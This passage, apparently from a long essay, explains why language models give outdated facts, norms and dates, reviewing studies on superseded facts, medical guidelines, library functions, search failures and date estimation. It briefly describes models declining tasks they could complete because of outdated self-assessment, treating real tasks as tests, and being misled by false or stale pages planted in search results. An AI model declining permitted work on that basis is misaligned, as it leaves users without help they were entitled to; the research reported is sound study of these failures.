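These results seem to contradict the Gemini cases, in which a model rejected true news despite plenty of evidence. The kind of claim may explain the difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) assumes that a model has no prior expectations about facts dated after its cutoff. That assumption is reasonable for a detail such as who won a minor election, where the model has little reason to expect a particular name, but it fails when the date itself looks suspicious or the news conflicts with something the model learned, such as who is president.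 FutureBench also did not test any Gemini models, so differences between developers may explain part of the contrast.

### What calibrated doubt would look like

A calibrated model would give the date, the event and each piece of evidence separate degrees of belief. The date deserves the most trust. A deployed model is always past its training cutoff, so it should expect a late date, and a starting belief of 90 per cent or more is much more accurate than 2 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers to add "Remember it is 2026 this year" to the prompt and to state that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025.

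A model should accept the date it is given without accepting everything supplied with it. The same Google page offers another instruction, meant to keep a model to supplied documents, under which it must treat anything outside them as completely untruthful. A model following that instruction would accept a true report in the documents, but it would also accept a forged one.

The right verdict on a news claim can change within hours as evidence appears. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, accounts for this by giving models the evidence available three days before an event's headline date, on that date, and three days after it. One of its two scores depends on whether that evidence was enough to support a judgment. By this standard, a model without search on the morning of 3 January 2026 should have said it could neither confirm nor deny Maduro's capture, while a model that found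 several independent news reports should have confirmed it.

An event can be real even if pictures of it are fake. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes fake photographs that circulated on the day of the capture. A careful model would have rejected the photographs but still accepted the news based on other reports.

How a model should act depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on what the model believes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treating a real task as a test does 100 units of harm, while treating a test as real does one. If *p* is the chance that the task is real, the model should treat it as real whenever 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1 per cent. Even the sceptical model that gives the date a 2 per cent chance of being genuine should therefore work as carefully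 as if it were certain the date was genuine.

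## Superseded facts and older norms

A model can accept today's date and still name a chief executive who left last year. The new name may be in its training data, but the model often gives the old one because the data contains years of writing about the former executive and only a few months about the successor. A model's norms can lag in the same way, though this lag is harder to measure and is not always a fault.

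### Why the old answer wins

Suppose a company had the same chief executive from 2015 to 2024 and appointed a new one in January 2025. About 1,000 web pages a year name whoever is chief executive at the time, and 100 pages from early 2025 still name the old one. The training data ends in June 2025.

| Period | Pages with the old name | Pages with the new name | Share with the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
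| 2015 to 2024 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| January to June 2025 | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| Whole period | 10,100 | 500 | 5% |

If a question has no date, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the new name about 5 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer, it never gives the new name. For a question about 2025, the new name is the more likely answer, because most pages from that year use it. Even if everyone stopped using the old name in June 2025, the new name would not catch up until early 2035.

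Real training is more complicated because developers select and weight the text. Training on the newest text last may also not be enough to update a model. *Carpe Diem* (2023) found that outdated facts, especially numbers and dates, were hard to remove from models through further training on newer versions of Wikipedia.

The example suggests testing whether a model has learned a new fact by adding a date to the question. The date should often bring out the new fact if the model has learned it but tends to give the old one, and should make little difference if the model never learned it.

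### Vietnam's new provinces

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. This changed thousands of facts at once, and official tables list the correct answer for each. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The researchers asked models which province a given ward, the smallest unit of local government, belongs to. Each question came in three forms: with no date, with a date after the reform, and with a mention of the reform. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this threshold.

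Without a date, 14 of those 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of the affected wards, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52 per cent. With a date, six models got every ward right, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 0 to 45 per cent. Some answers named both provinces. Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then added that it had changed, which would help a person but mislead a program that reads only the first province named.

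These questions included the old province, so a model could have copied it. When Phan and Nguyen left it out, 19 of the 20 models still gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of wards. But the questions also named abolished districts, so a careful reader might think they were about the old map. To check this, the researchers asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, so the wording explains much of their earlier behaviour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the ward names that had also existed before the reform, which the wording doesn't explain.

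A date might also push a model to change its answers whether or not they were right. Phan and Nguyen therefore included wards whose province had stayed the same. The date hardly affected GPT-6's answers about these wards, but it lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 percentage points because they assigned some of these wards to a neighbouring province.

The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 per cent of wards. Van Adrichem and colleagues similarly found verb tense hard to change with a system prompt. Phan and Nguyen also gave six models a tool for looking up the date, without telling them to use it, and five never used it.

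Phan and Nguyen's results show that the new fact was present but not why the old one prevailed, because they did not examine the models' training text. They suggest that there was more text about the old map.

### When both answers are in the weights

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same conflict in 8,746 cases where one person had succeeded another in a post, such as head of government or head coach. The researchers tested four open models with up to eight billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the cases where it gave the new holder a reasonable probability when the question included a date.

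In 4 to 10 per cent of those cases, the model preferred the old holder when the question had no date. Adding a short date to the start of the question made the model prefer the new holder in 61 to 81 per cent of these conflicts. The researchers also copied internal activity at a single layer near the end of the network from a run with a dated question into a run with an undated one. This changed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of cases, which is further evidence that the weights already held the new fact.

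In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes made in 2020 and 2021. We would expect such a peak from the page counts, because the new name has had time to become as common as the old one after an early change, and the model has barely learned the new name after a very late one. But Hossain and colleagues did not count names in the training text, so the peak supports this explanation only indirectly.

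Whether a model gives a current or an outdated answer also depends on the form of the question. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a 2025 test built from time-stamped reports by two cloud computing services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6 to 31 per cent lower on facts that had changed. Models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves.

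*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, all now old, on a broader range of general facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 79 out of 100. Across models, recall was best for heads of state, averaging about 80, and much worse for companies (56), athletes (43) and organisations (26). Zhu and colleagues think this is because public sources contain far more information with dates for heads of state than for, say, football transfers.

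The researchers also showed models passages from the wrong period. Scores fell by an average of 18 per cent when the question was about the present and the passage was outdated, and by 48 per cent when the question was about the past and the passage was recent. GPT-4o wrongly took its answer from a recent passage in 15 per cent of cases when the passage included dates, and in 40 per cent when the researchers removed them. So although models tend to give outdated facts when they answer from memory, a new fact in the prompt can displace an old one that is the right answer.

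### Changed medical advice

In its 2024 guidelines, the European Association of Urology advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for a cancer of the urinary tract. It removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for that use. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model could keep recommending an abandoned treatment. Such advice can be hard to recognise as outdated because the model can support it with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

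In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose superseded advice. They produced 721 multiple-choice questions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. The options were the current recommendation, a superseded one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the superseded one 15 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, chose the current recommendation 54 per cent of the time and the superseded one 27 per cent.

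Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. This fits the frequency explanation, since other authors have had longer to cite the older guidelines. However, when a question asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, accuracy was only 25 to 54 per cent of its level for current versions. This fits the explanation less well, because these questions should have been easier if old advice simply outweighed new advice.

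The models may have learned many recommendations without learning when each one applied. Guan and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right point in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, and in 78 per cent its answers followed no coherent pattern.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 512 questions on which the verdict had changed in reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical research and updates its reviews as new studies appear. In 2011, for example, the evidence was too weak to show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, a new review concluded that they may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

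Vladika and colleagues asked eight models whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 per cent of cases, but random guessing among the three verdicts would produce it a third of the time. Two of the models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the latest verdicts better than the outdated ones.

The study has stronger evidence about the cause, because the researchers could search OLMo 2's public training text for the title of every review. The number of matches fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Of the studies of outdated answers covered here, this one comes closest to connecting them with counts in real training text, but it does not show that the more frequent titles caused particular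 errors.

Giving models the new guideline removes most of the outdated advice but leaves other mistakes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised it in 90.8 per cent and fully incorporated it in 58.5 per cent.

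Only 5.9 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers retained outdated content. More often, the model omitted something, such as a condition patients had to meet, or misstated the strength of the recommendation. In a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers that deliberately included many failures, two clinicians judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect.

### Replaced functions in software

Maintainers of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, regularly rename or replace parts of them. The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced the function torch.gels with torch.lstsq in 2019, then replaced that with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021. Programs using each of the three names remain online.

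*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models scored on unchanged and changed functions across 29 versions of three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the changed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the most recent versions. Letting models reason first raised their scores, but the gap grew from one version to the next at the same rate as without reasoning.

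Describing what the required function does raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but naming the library version did not help. Giving a date worked much better in the Vietnamese test. This may be because news about the reform in the training text usually includes its date, while code rarely includes the version it was written for. A version number would then give the model little help in separating old code from new.

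Few of the wrong functions in this test were obsolete. Models tended to fall back on common functions that exist in most versions. Outdated knowledge showed up more when a model had to list a function's parameters (the settings a program passes to it). Between 6 and 14 per cent of the parameters belonged to a different version.

Whether a model suggests a replaced function can depend more on the surrounding code than on how common the function is overall. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 28,125 real pieces of code that used either a replaced function or its successor. They cut each piece off just before the function and asked seven models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5, to continue. When a model chose one of the two functions, it chose the replaced one 25 to 37 per cent of the time. That rate was 70 to 90 per cent when the original programmer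 had used the replaced function, and 9 to 18 per cent when the programmer had used the successor.

In the code that Wang and colleagues collected, successors outnumbered the functions they replaced by about two to one. If the training data had the same ratio, a model that followed overall counts would favour the successor even when completing old code. The model's choice depends instead on how often each function follows code like that in the prompt. A programmer who maintains an old project supplies old code with every request, which makes an outdated answer more likely.

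*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the finished code ran. It set 328 problems, each for a stated version of a library, and the leading models of the time solved 48 to 51 per cent. In one failure, GPT-4o mini drew a chart with a setting that the plotting library seaborn had replaced. The stated versions date from 2014 to 2023, so a model could also fail by using something too new. The scores therefore measure how well models match code to a version, not lag alone.

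In software, many of these mistakes produce an error message, whereas a patient who follows outdated medical advice may never find out that it was outdated. When Misra and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the errors from a failed test, its success rate rose from 49 to 66 per cent.

### Overruled decisions and amended laws

Courts sometimes overrule their own earlier decisions, and a lawyer who relies on an overruled case may lose. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases from the US Supreme Court. Each model received the full text of the later decision and had to identify the earlier case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 73 per cent of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71 per cent. The other three models scored between 1 and 33 per cent.

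Next, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was yes for all 236 pairs, but GPT-5 answered no for 55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Both models did understand the order of events, since they correctly rejected every reversed question, in which the earlier case would have had to overrule the later one.

These results are weak evidence of lag, because the answer was in the text the models were given. The test measures how well they read long legal documents, not whether they rely on overruled cases from memory. GPT-5 also did worst on the oldest decisions, with 35 per cent correct for those before 1882 and 82 per cent for those since 1954. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar language and citations of older opinions.

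Phan and Nguyen mention a Vietnamese legal test in which models chose outdated legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions about German statutes to study two opposite errors. A model may apply an old rule after parliament has amended it, or apply the new rule to events that the old one still governs. For example, a dispute about a 2019 contract may depend on the law as it stood that year. Lawyers therefore need a model that keeps superseded rules and links each to the period when it applied. Prior and colleagues conclude that reliable legal answers require strict checks on which version of a law was in force.

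### Where a model's norms come from

A norm is a standard for how people should act or speak. A model's norms come from three sources, each with its own date.

A model learns attitudes and wording from its pretraining text. Much of that text is old, so where attitudes have since changed, the older attitude may be more common in it.

Post-training adds the preferences that people, or models, had when they wrote example conversations and rated answers. Example conversations can teach a model to state a certain year or to disbelieve later dates, so they probably pass on habits of tone and judgement too. Vladika and colleagues noticed one such habit in GPT-4o, which usually wrote that "studies have shown" something without naming a study. They think the model learned this style at the end of its training.

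Written rules are the source whose age is easiest to determine. Some developers publish a constitution, a document that describes how a model should behave. A company can revise the document in a day, but a rule learned in training changes only when the company trains again. The content of a rule can also be much older than the document. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew partly on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

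A model released in late 2026 could therefore combine attitudes from the web of the 2010s, a tone that raters liked in 2024 and rules from 2026. The rules and examples probably have the most influence on the subjects they cover. On other subjects, the model relies almost entirely on its pretraining text.

### How much is known about older norms

Researchers have measured outdated facts far more than outdated norms. The best evidence on norms concerns professional standards, because professional bodies date and publish each revision. A clinical guideline is partly a norm, since two panels of doctors can agree on a trial's results but disagree on how much risk is acceptable. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7 per cent of cases where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0 per cent where it had added a new one.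 Revising an existing judgement thus seems harder for the model than adding a new one, although this result comes from one small model.

Claims about lag in everyday language and attitudes rest more on argument than on measurement. In *LLMs are lagging indicators*, Robbins argues that models are best used as archives of consensus. New slang begins in chat groups and video comments and takes time to reach the more permanent websites that supply training text. Professional practices have a similar delay, and by the time enough people have described one for a model to learn it, its inventors may have moved on.

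A commenter on the essay replies that this delay is a choice. Companies already retrain recommendation systems and spam filters daily or even hourly, and the commenter estimates that a few hundred graphics processors could keep a leading model up to date with all new high-quality English text. Another commenter objects that even a model with the latest data would favour what is most common in its training text. The page counts support this objection, because daily training would add the first pages about a new chief executive sooner but leave the 10,000 old ones in place.

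A survey that has asked the same question for decades would allow a direct test of whether a model's norms are out of date. If approval of some practice rose evenly from 30 per cent in 2005 to 70 per cent in 2025, a model whose answers implied 50 per cent approval would match the public of 2015. But people who write online may differ from people who answer surveys, so the gap between the model and today's public could reflect who wrote the training text and not when they wrote it. Researchers could separate these explanations by using many questions, including some on which approval had fallen. A lagging model should understate approval where it has risen and overstate it where it has fallen, whereas a model that merely reflects a more approving group of writers should overstate it in both cases.

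### Assumptions about AI

Text about AI goes out of date especially quickly, and new publications often repeat old results. *Time Present and Time Past* came out in 2026, but its review of earlier tests reports that even GPT-4, a 2023 model, was clearly worse than people at understanding time. A model trained on many such passages could learn that AI in general is bad at this. It could also learn from GitChameleon 2.0 that the best models fail half of all problems involving a particular library version, long after those models have been replaced.

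A model can underestimate its own abilities for the same reason. Its training text contains many descriptions of what language models can't do, nearly all of them about earlier models. If it relies on them, it may decline a task it could complete, or suggest a clumsy workaround.

A model's estimates of how long work takes can also be outdated, because most of the text it learned them from describes people working without AI. Suppose a programmer asks for a plan to convert 200 test files to a new format. A model relying on old project reports might allow two weeks and recommend converting only the most important files, when a coding agent might convert all of them in an afternoon. But an estimate of one afternoon could also be wrong, since someone may need three days to review the result, so an accurate plan needs a current estimate for each step.

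These examples are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common such errors are or how much harm they do. A test would be easy to design. Researchers could ask a model to predict how long an agent will take on each of a set of tasks, or whether it will succeed, and then run the agent to check the predictions.

### Whether lag in norms is a fault

Vietnam's National Assembly made the old map wrong by passing a resolution, but a moral view does not become wrong that way. A survey can show that most people have changed their minds, but not that they were right to do so. A model with older norms differs from current opinion, which makes it worse only if the change was an improvement.

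Some older norms were plainly wrong. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, after decades in which medical writing had treated it as one. A model that weighted those older texts by their number would insult people and might give them harmful advice. It would also give little weight to the objections of people whom the old norm treated badly, because they wrote few of the texts that upheld it. The model would lag because the old view takes up more pages, not because anyone had examined the reasons for the change and found them weak.

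But norms can also get worse. In the early twentieth century, eugenics was a new idea with wide support among scientists, and more than half of American states passed laws allowing forced sterilisation. A model that lagged behind that change would have given better advice than an up-to-date one. Lag can also help in medicine. If a model had missed the 2024 advice on sacituzumab govitecan, its advice would have matched the 2025 guideline.

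As with plasticity, the best response to an unreliable cue is a weak one, and a recent shift in opinion is an unreliable cue if many such shifts later reverse. Being slow to adopt new norms also makes a model harder to manipulate. If a month of coordinated posting could change a model's norms, a government or company could use this tactic to influence everyone who relies on the model.

The history of eugenics also shows why lag is a weak safeguard. A model that was slow to accept eugenics would have been just as slow to reject it, because by then its training text would have contained decades of support. Lag delays good and bad changes alike, and the delay is longest where people have written most about the old norm. A written rule that explains when to keep an older standard is a more reliable way to build in caution, and the developer can revise it if the reasons change. The argument about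 manipulation is stronger, since a delay gives people time to notice an attack whichever norm is right.

There is a strong case for following the latest version of a professional standard. The body that issued it has usually examined the evidence and published its reasons, and it can correct itself, as the urologists did. Moral questions seldom have such a body, so a model can help a user more by explaining how and why opinion has changed than by presenting any one year's majority view as settled.

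Norms about AI often depend on facts that are changing. For example, the rule that a person should check every line of code a model writes made good sense when leading models failed half of the GitChameleon problems. If models now make fewer mistakes, that reason for the rule is weaker. But other reasons are stronger if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot or if the code controls more important systems. A model that repeats the rule because it was common in 2025 may be right, but confirming that would require current error rates.

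## Correcting old assumptions during use

A deployed model has a kind of plasticity, similar to the great tit's adjustment to a warm spring. It can read the current date in its prompt, search the web, or estimate how much time has passed since its training cutoff. None of this changes its weights, so it starts every new conversation with the same old assumptions.

### The date in the prompt

Anthropic puts the current date and time into the system prompt of its Claude apps. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces the version of 9 November 2026, which gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, the model should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. If a user mentions a later event that the model can't check, it should neither confirm nor deny it. If asked who holds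 an office, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and suggest a web search.

A developer can edit a prompt much faster than train a model. On 30 October, the Opus 5 prompt listed Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Anthropic changed the prompt the same day to list it instead, so Opus 5 could name a model that did not exist when its own training ended.

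A prompt can also correct outdated assumptions one fact at a time. Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without that line, the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic trained both 4.6 models on data up to August 2025, so the inauguration was probably in their training text but outweighed by older material. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has reliable knowledge up to January 2026.

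These corrections reach only people who use the apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates do not apply to programs that call Claude through the API, so developers have to supply the date. In August 2025, however, Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, which suggests that OpenAI adds the date itself. The newsletter Bashmatica reports that OpenAI's prompt format for its open models has required fields for the current date and the knowledge cutoff.

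A model that isn't given the current date may write an old one with no sign of doubt. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), a user of the coding tool Cursor describes asking it for the day's date on 7 October 2025. The tool wrote 27 January 2025 in several files, including a changelog and some web pages, and the user found the mistake only by checking the files by hand.

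### What a stated date leaves unchanged

A date in the prompt helps most when a task plainly depends on it, such as working out someone's age or the days left before a deadline. Many other tasks depend on the date without mentioning it. If someone asks what a new kitchen should cost, a model may quote the prices most common in its training text, even though the prompt gives a date several years later. To do better, it would have to connect the date with inflation without being asked. Similarly, the small OLMo2 model stated the year from its prompt in 94.6 per cent of cases but matched its verb tense to that year in only 1.7 per cent.

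Including a date in a question often gets a model to give the newer fact, but a developer can't easily tell which questions need one. Hossain and colleagues built a detector for cases in which a model gives an outdated answer even though it has also learned a newer one. The detector did little better than chance on subjects that were not in its training data. Adding a date to every question would make a detector unnecessary, but in the Vietnamese test doing so made two models less accurate about provinces that had not changed.

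A stated date also fails to control which knowledge a model uses. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to treat an earlier date as today. In one task, the model had to imagine that it was 1 September 2022 and predict Meta's share price a year later. The researchers kept only cases where the model could recall the real price, and counted a prediction within 3 per cent of it as a leak of later knowledge. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, often leaked. The problem persisted across five prompting methods, including one that explicitly forbade using later information.

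Those models are old, and ignoring a known fact is a different task from allowing for an unknown one. Some of the questions also made leaks more likely, because they asked for the date of an event that the model was supposed to treat as unknown. Still, the results are consistent with the others in that a model can accept a date as a fact about the conversation and go on using knowledge from a different time.

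### Noticing that a question needs a search

Search can supply facts missing from the prompt. This works only if the model identifies that the question depends on recent information, writes a suitable query, finds a current page and accepts its contents as correct.

Models often rely on a question's wording to decide whether to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers lay outside their stored knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches for 98 to 99 per cent of questions with a time cue, such as "recent" or "2025", but for only 77 to 82 per cent of those without one. Mistral Small did so for 34 per cent of questions with a time cue and 2 per cent of those without. The researchers sorted the questions using a crude word filter devised after the experiment, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two groups.

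Instructions about when to search can also leave outdated assumptions uncorrected. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) prints instructions that researchers extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They tell the model to search when a question involves news, prices, policies or other changeable matters, when it would otherwise refuse because its knowledge might be out of date, and when it has low confidence in an obscure fact. If a subject doesn't look changeable, an outdated assumption about it may not trigger any of these conditions. OpenAI did not publish these instructions, and a model can misreport its own prompt. Anthropic publishes its prompts only in a version for some chats with search off, so outsiders can't compare its rules for searching.

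Safety limits, for example, look settled. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that used older, less protective limits to give advice on occupational exposure and expressed no uncertainty.

A model may rely on outdated information even when the question strongly hints that something has changed. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested a version of GPT that could choose whether to search. Its answer to the query "ricky hatton cause of death" was that the boxer was alive. On trending topics, its answers averaged 51 per cent coverage, compared with 72 per cent for a version of GPT built around search. But searching every time is wasteful, since many questions concern facts that do not change.

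### Five questions for three chatbots

In September 2026, Tom's Guide put five questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all of which can search the web. ChatGPT answered all five correctly, Gemini four and Claude two. All three gave the right answers on the 2026 World Cup winner and Apple's additions to Siri in iOS 27. Claude missed the iPhone 18 and Google Home's new support for other companies' AI. Gemini gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as the latest Claude models, although Fable 5.1 had already come out.

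Claude also got the question about Anthropic's models wrong, but it may have muddled correct information in its prompt rather than relied on old training text. It named Opus 5 as the newest flagship available to the public, then mentioned Fable 5.1 as part of a tier that only a few trusted organisations could use. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 describes an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in very similar terms.

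This was a small, informal trial. The article doesn't record whether each chatbot searched, so a wrong answer could mean that the chatbot never searched, found an old page or misread a new one.

### Finding the right page and still failing

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They gave 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three existing tests. Search raised the score of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 26.4 to 49.3 per cent, and that of the small Qwen3-8B rose only from 11.8 to 16.0 per cent.

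For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. If it hadn't, they checked whether the query was at fault, for example because it named the wrong time. An old assumption can spoil a search this way, since a model that puts last year in its query will tend to find last year's pages. They then ran the model again with only the correct pages. If it answered correctly, they added the other pages back, and a second failure showed that those pages had misled it.

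For the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main problem arose after retrieval. They often had the information they needed but were misled by conflicting pages. Models can also stop too early, and *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tracks how often they rely on the short extracts in search results without opening any page.

Hu and colleagues tested which pages mislead models by adding different kinds of distraction to fixed sets of documents. As one remedy, they had the model judge the relevance and reliability of every document before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without this filtering step.

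| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | With filtering | Qwen3.8-27B | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Plus outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Plus false pages, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Plus false pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

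Outdated pages did little damage on their own, because a model can usually just pick the newest page. This fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question, or when somebody has put a new date on an old article. Filtering helped both models against false pages, but it cut a third model's score (GLM-4.7-Flash) from 34.8 to 19.8 per cent when addresses were visible. The false pages were artificial and numerous, so ordinary searches should usually produce better results than those in the last two rows.

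### When memory and a page disagree

Neither a model's memory nor the web is reliable enough to always be trusted over the other. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a 2025 study, Astute RAG, in which models answered questions using a commercial search engine. When a model's memory conflicted with the retrieved text, the memory was right 47.4 per cent of the time, so a rule of always trusting the text would have been right in at most 52.6 per cent of these cases. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about one way that rule can fail, when an outdated page overrides a correct answer.

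A better policy would be to rely more on memory for facts that hardly ever change, such as capital cities, and more on a recent page for facts that change often. Models seem to lean the other way. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. The passages easily changed answers about facts that never change, but were less effective for facts that change regularly. *Don't Pick a Winner* likewise found that its system sometimes relied on an outdated memory over a current database.

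If this pattern persists in newer models, they are least able to correct old assumptions where they most need to. But the 2024 experiments used altered passages, and current models may behave differently with real search results. A model may also reject good results because it mistakes them for a simulation, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

### Estimating the date without a clock

If a model has neither a date nor a tool, it can still estimate how much time has passed. It takes its training cutoff, adds the usual gap between cutoff and release, and then adds half of a typical service life:

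estimated date = cutoff + gap before release + ½ × service life

If people use a model evenly from release to retirement, the best guess of the current date is the release date plus half the service life. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. The release is about five months after the cutoff, and half the planned year of service is six months, so the best guess is 11 months after the cutoff.

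Amazon's cloud service began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 8 September 2026 and will keep it for at least a year. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) gives dates for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a much longer gap. The table assumes a year of service for all three.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Best guess | Months after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
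| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 8 March 2027 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 22 |

A model should use its own developer's pattern to estimate the date if it can. If Gemini 3.5 Flash used the 11 months that suit Fable 5, it would guess December 2025, five months before anyone could use it.

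A model can't learn its own release date from its training text, so it has to estimate the date from how long after their cutoffs earlier models were released. For Fable 5, these would include Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which came out about seven, eight and six months after their reliable cutoffs. The average gap of seven months gives an estimate of February 2027, two months later than the date in the table. The pattern can also become outdated. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only two months after its cutoff, and a model that had learned the older gaps would guess too late a date.

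Service lives also vary. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 available for 12 months, Sonnet 4.5 for 14, and Haiku 3 for about 25. A longer service life makes the average date of use later, but many customers switch to a newer model before the old one retires, which makes the average earlier.

### Why the cutoff is probably later than it seems

A model that doesn't know its official cutoff may estimate it from where its knowledge thins out. This makes the cutoff seem too early, because the training text contains so little about the last few months before it. Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge only up to February 2025, but Anthropic trained it on data up to July. A model estimating its cutoff this way should therefore choose a later date than its first impression, by several months in a case like this.

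The gap must start from the same cutoff as the estimate. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, eight months after its reliable knowledge ended in February and three months after its training data ended in July. Adding 8 + 6 = 14 months to February or 3 + 6 = 9 months to July gives April 2026. Confusing the two cutoffs and adding nine months to February would give November 2025, five months too early.

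### Why the model should still name a date

A model will use some year when it chooses a verb tense, quotes a price or fills in a form, even if it replies that it can't know the date because the estimate is uncertain. Without an explicit estimate, the year it uses will tend to be an old one.

A rough guess at the date is much more accurate than the cutoff month. If people use Fable 5 evenly from June 2026 to June 2027, the cutoff month is wrong by 11 months on average, while the best guess is wrong by three months on average and never by more than six. On the same assumption, Fable 5 should assign a probability of 56 per cent to the year being 2026 and 44 per cent to 2027. For GPT-6 Astra, 2027 is the better answer, with a probability of 68 per cent, although its training text stops in April 2026.

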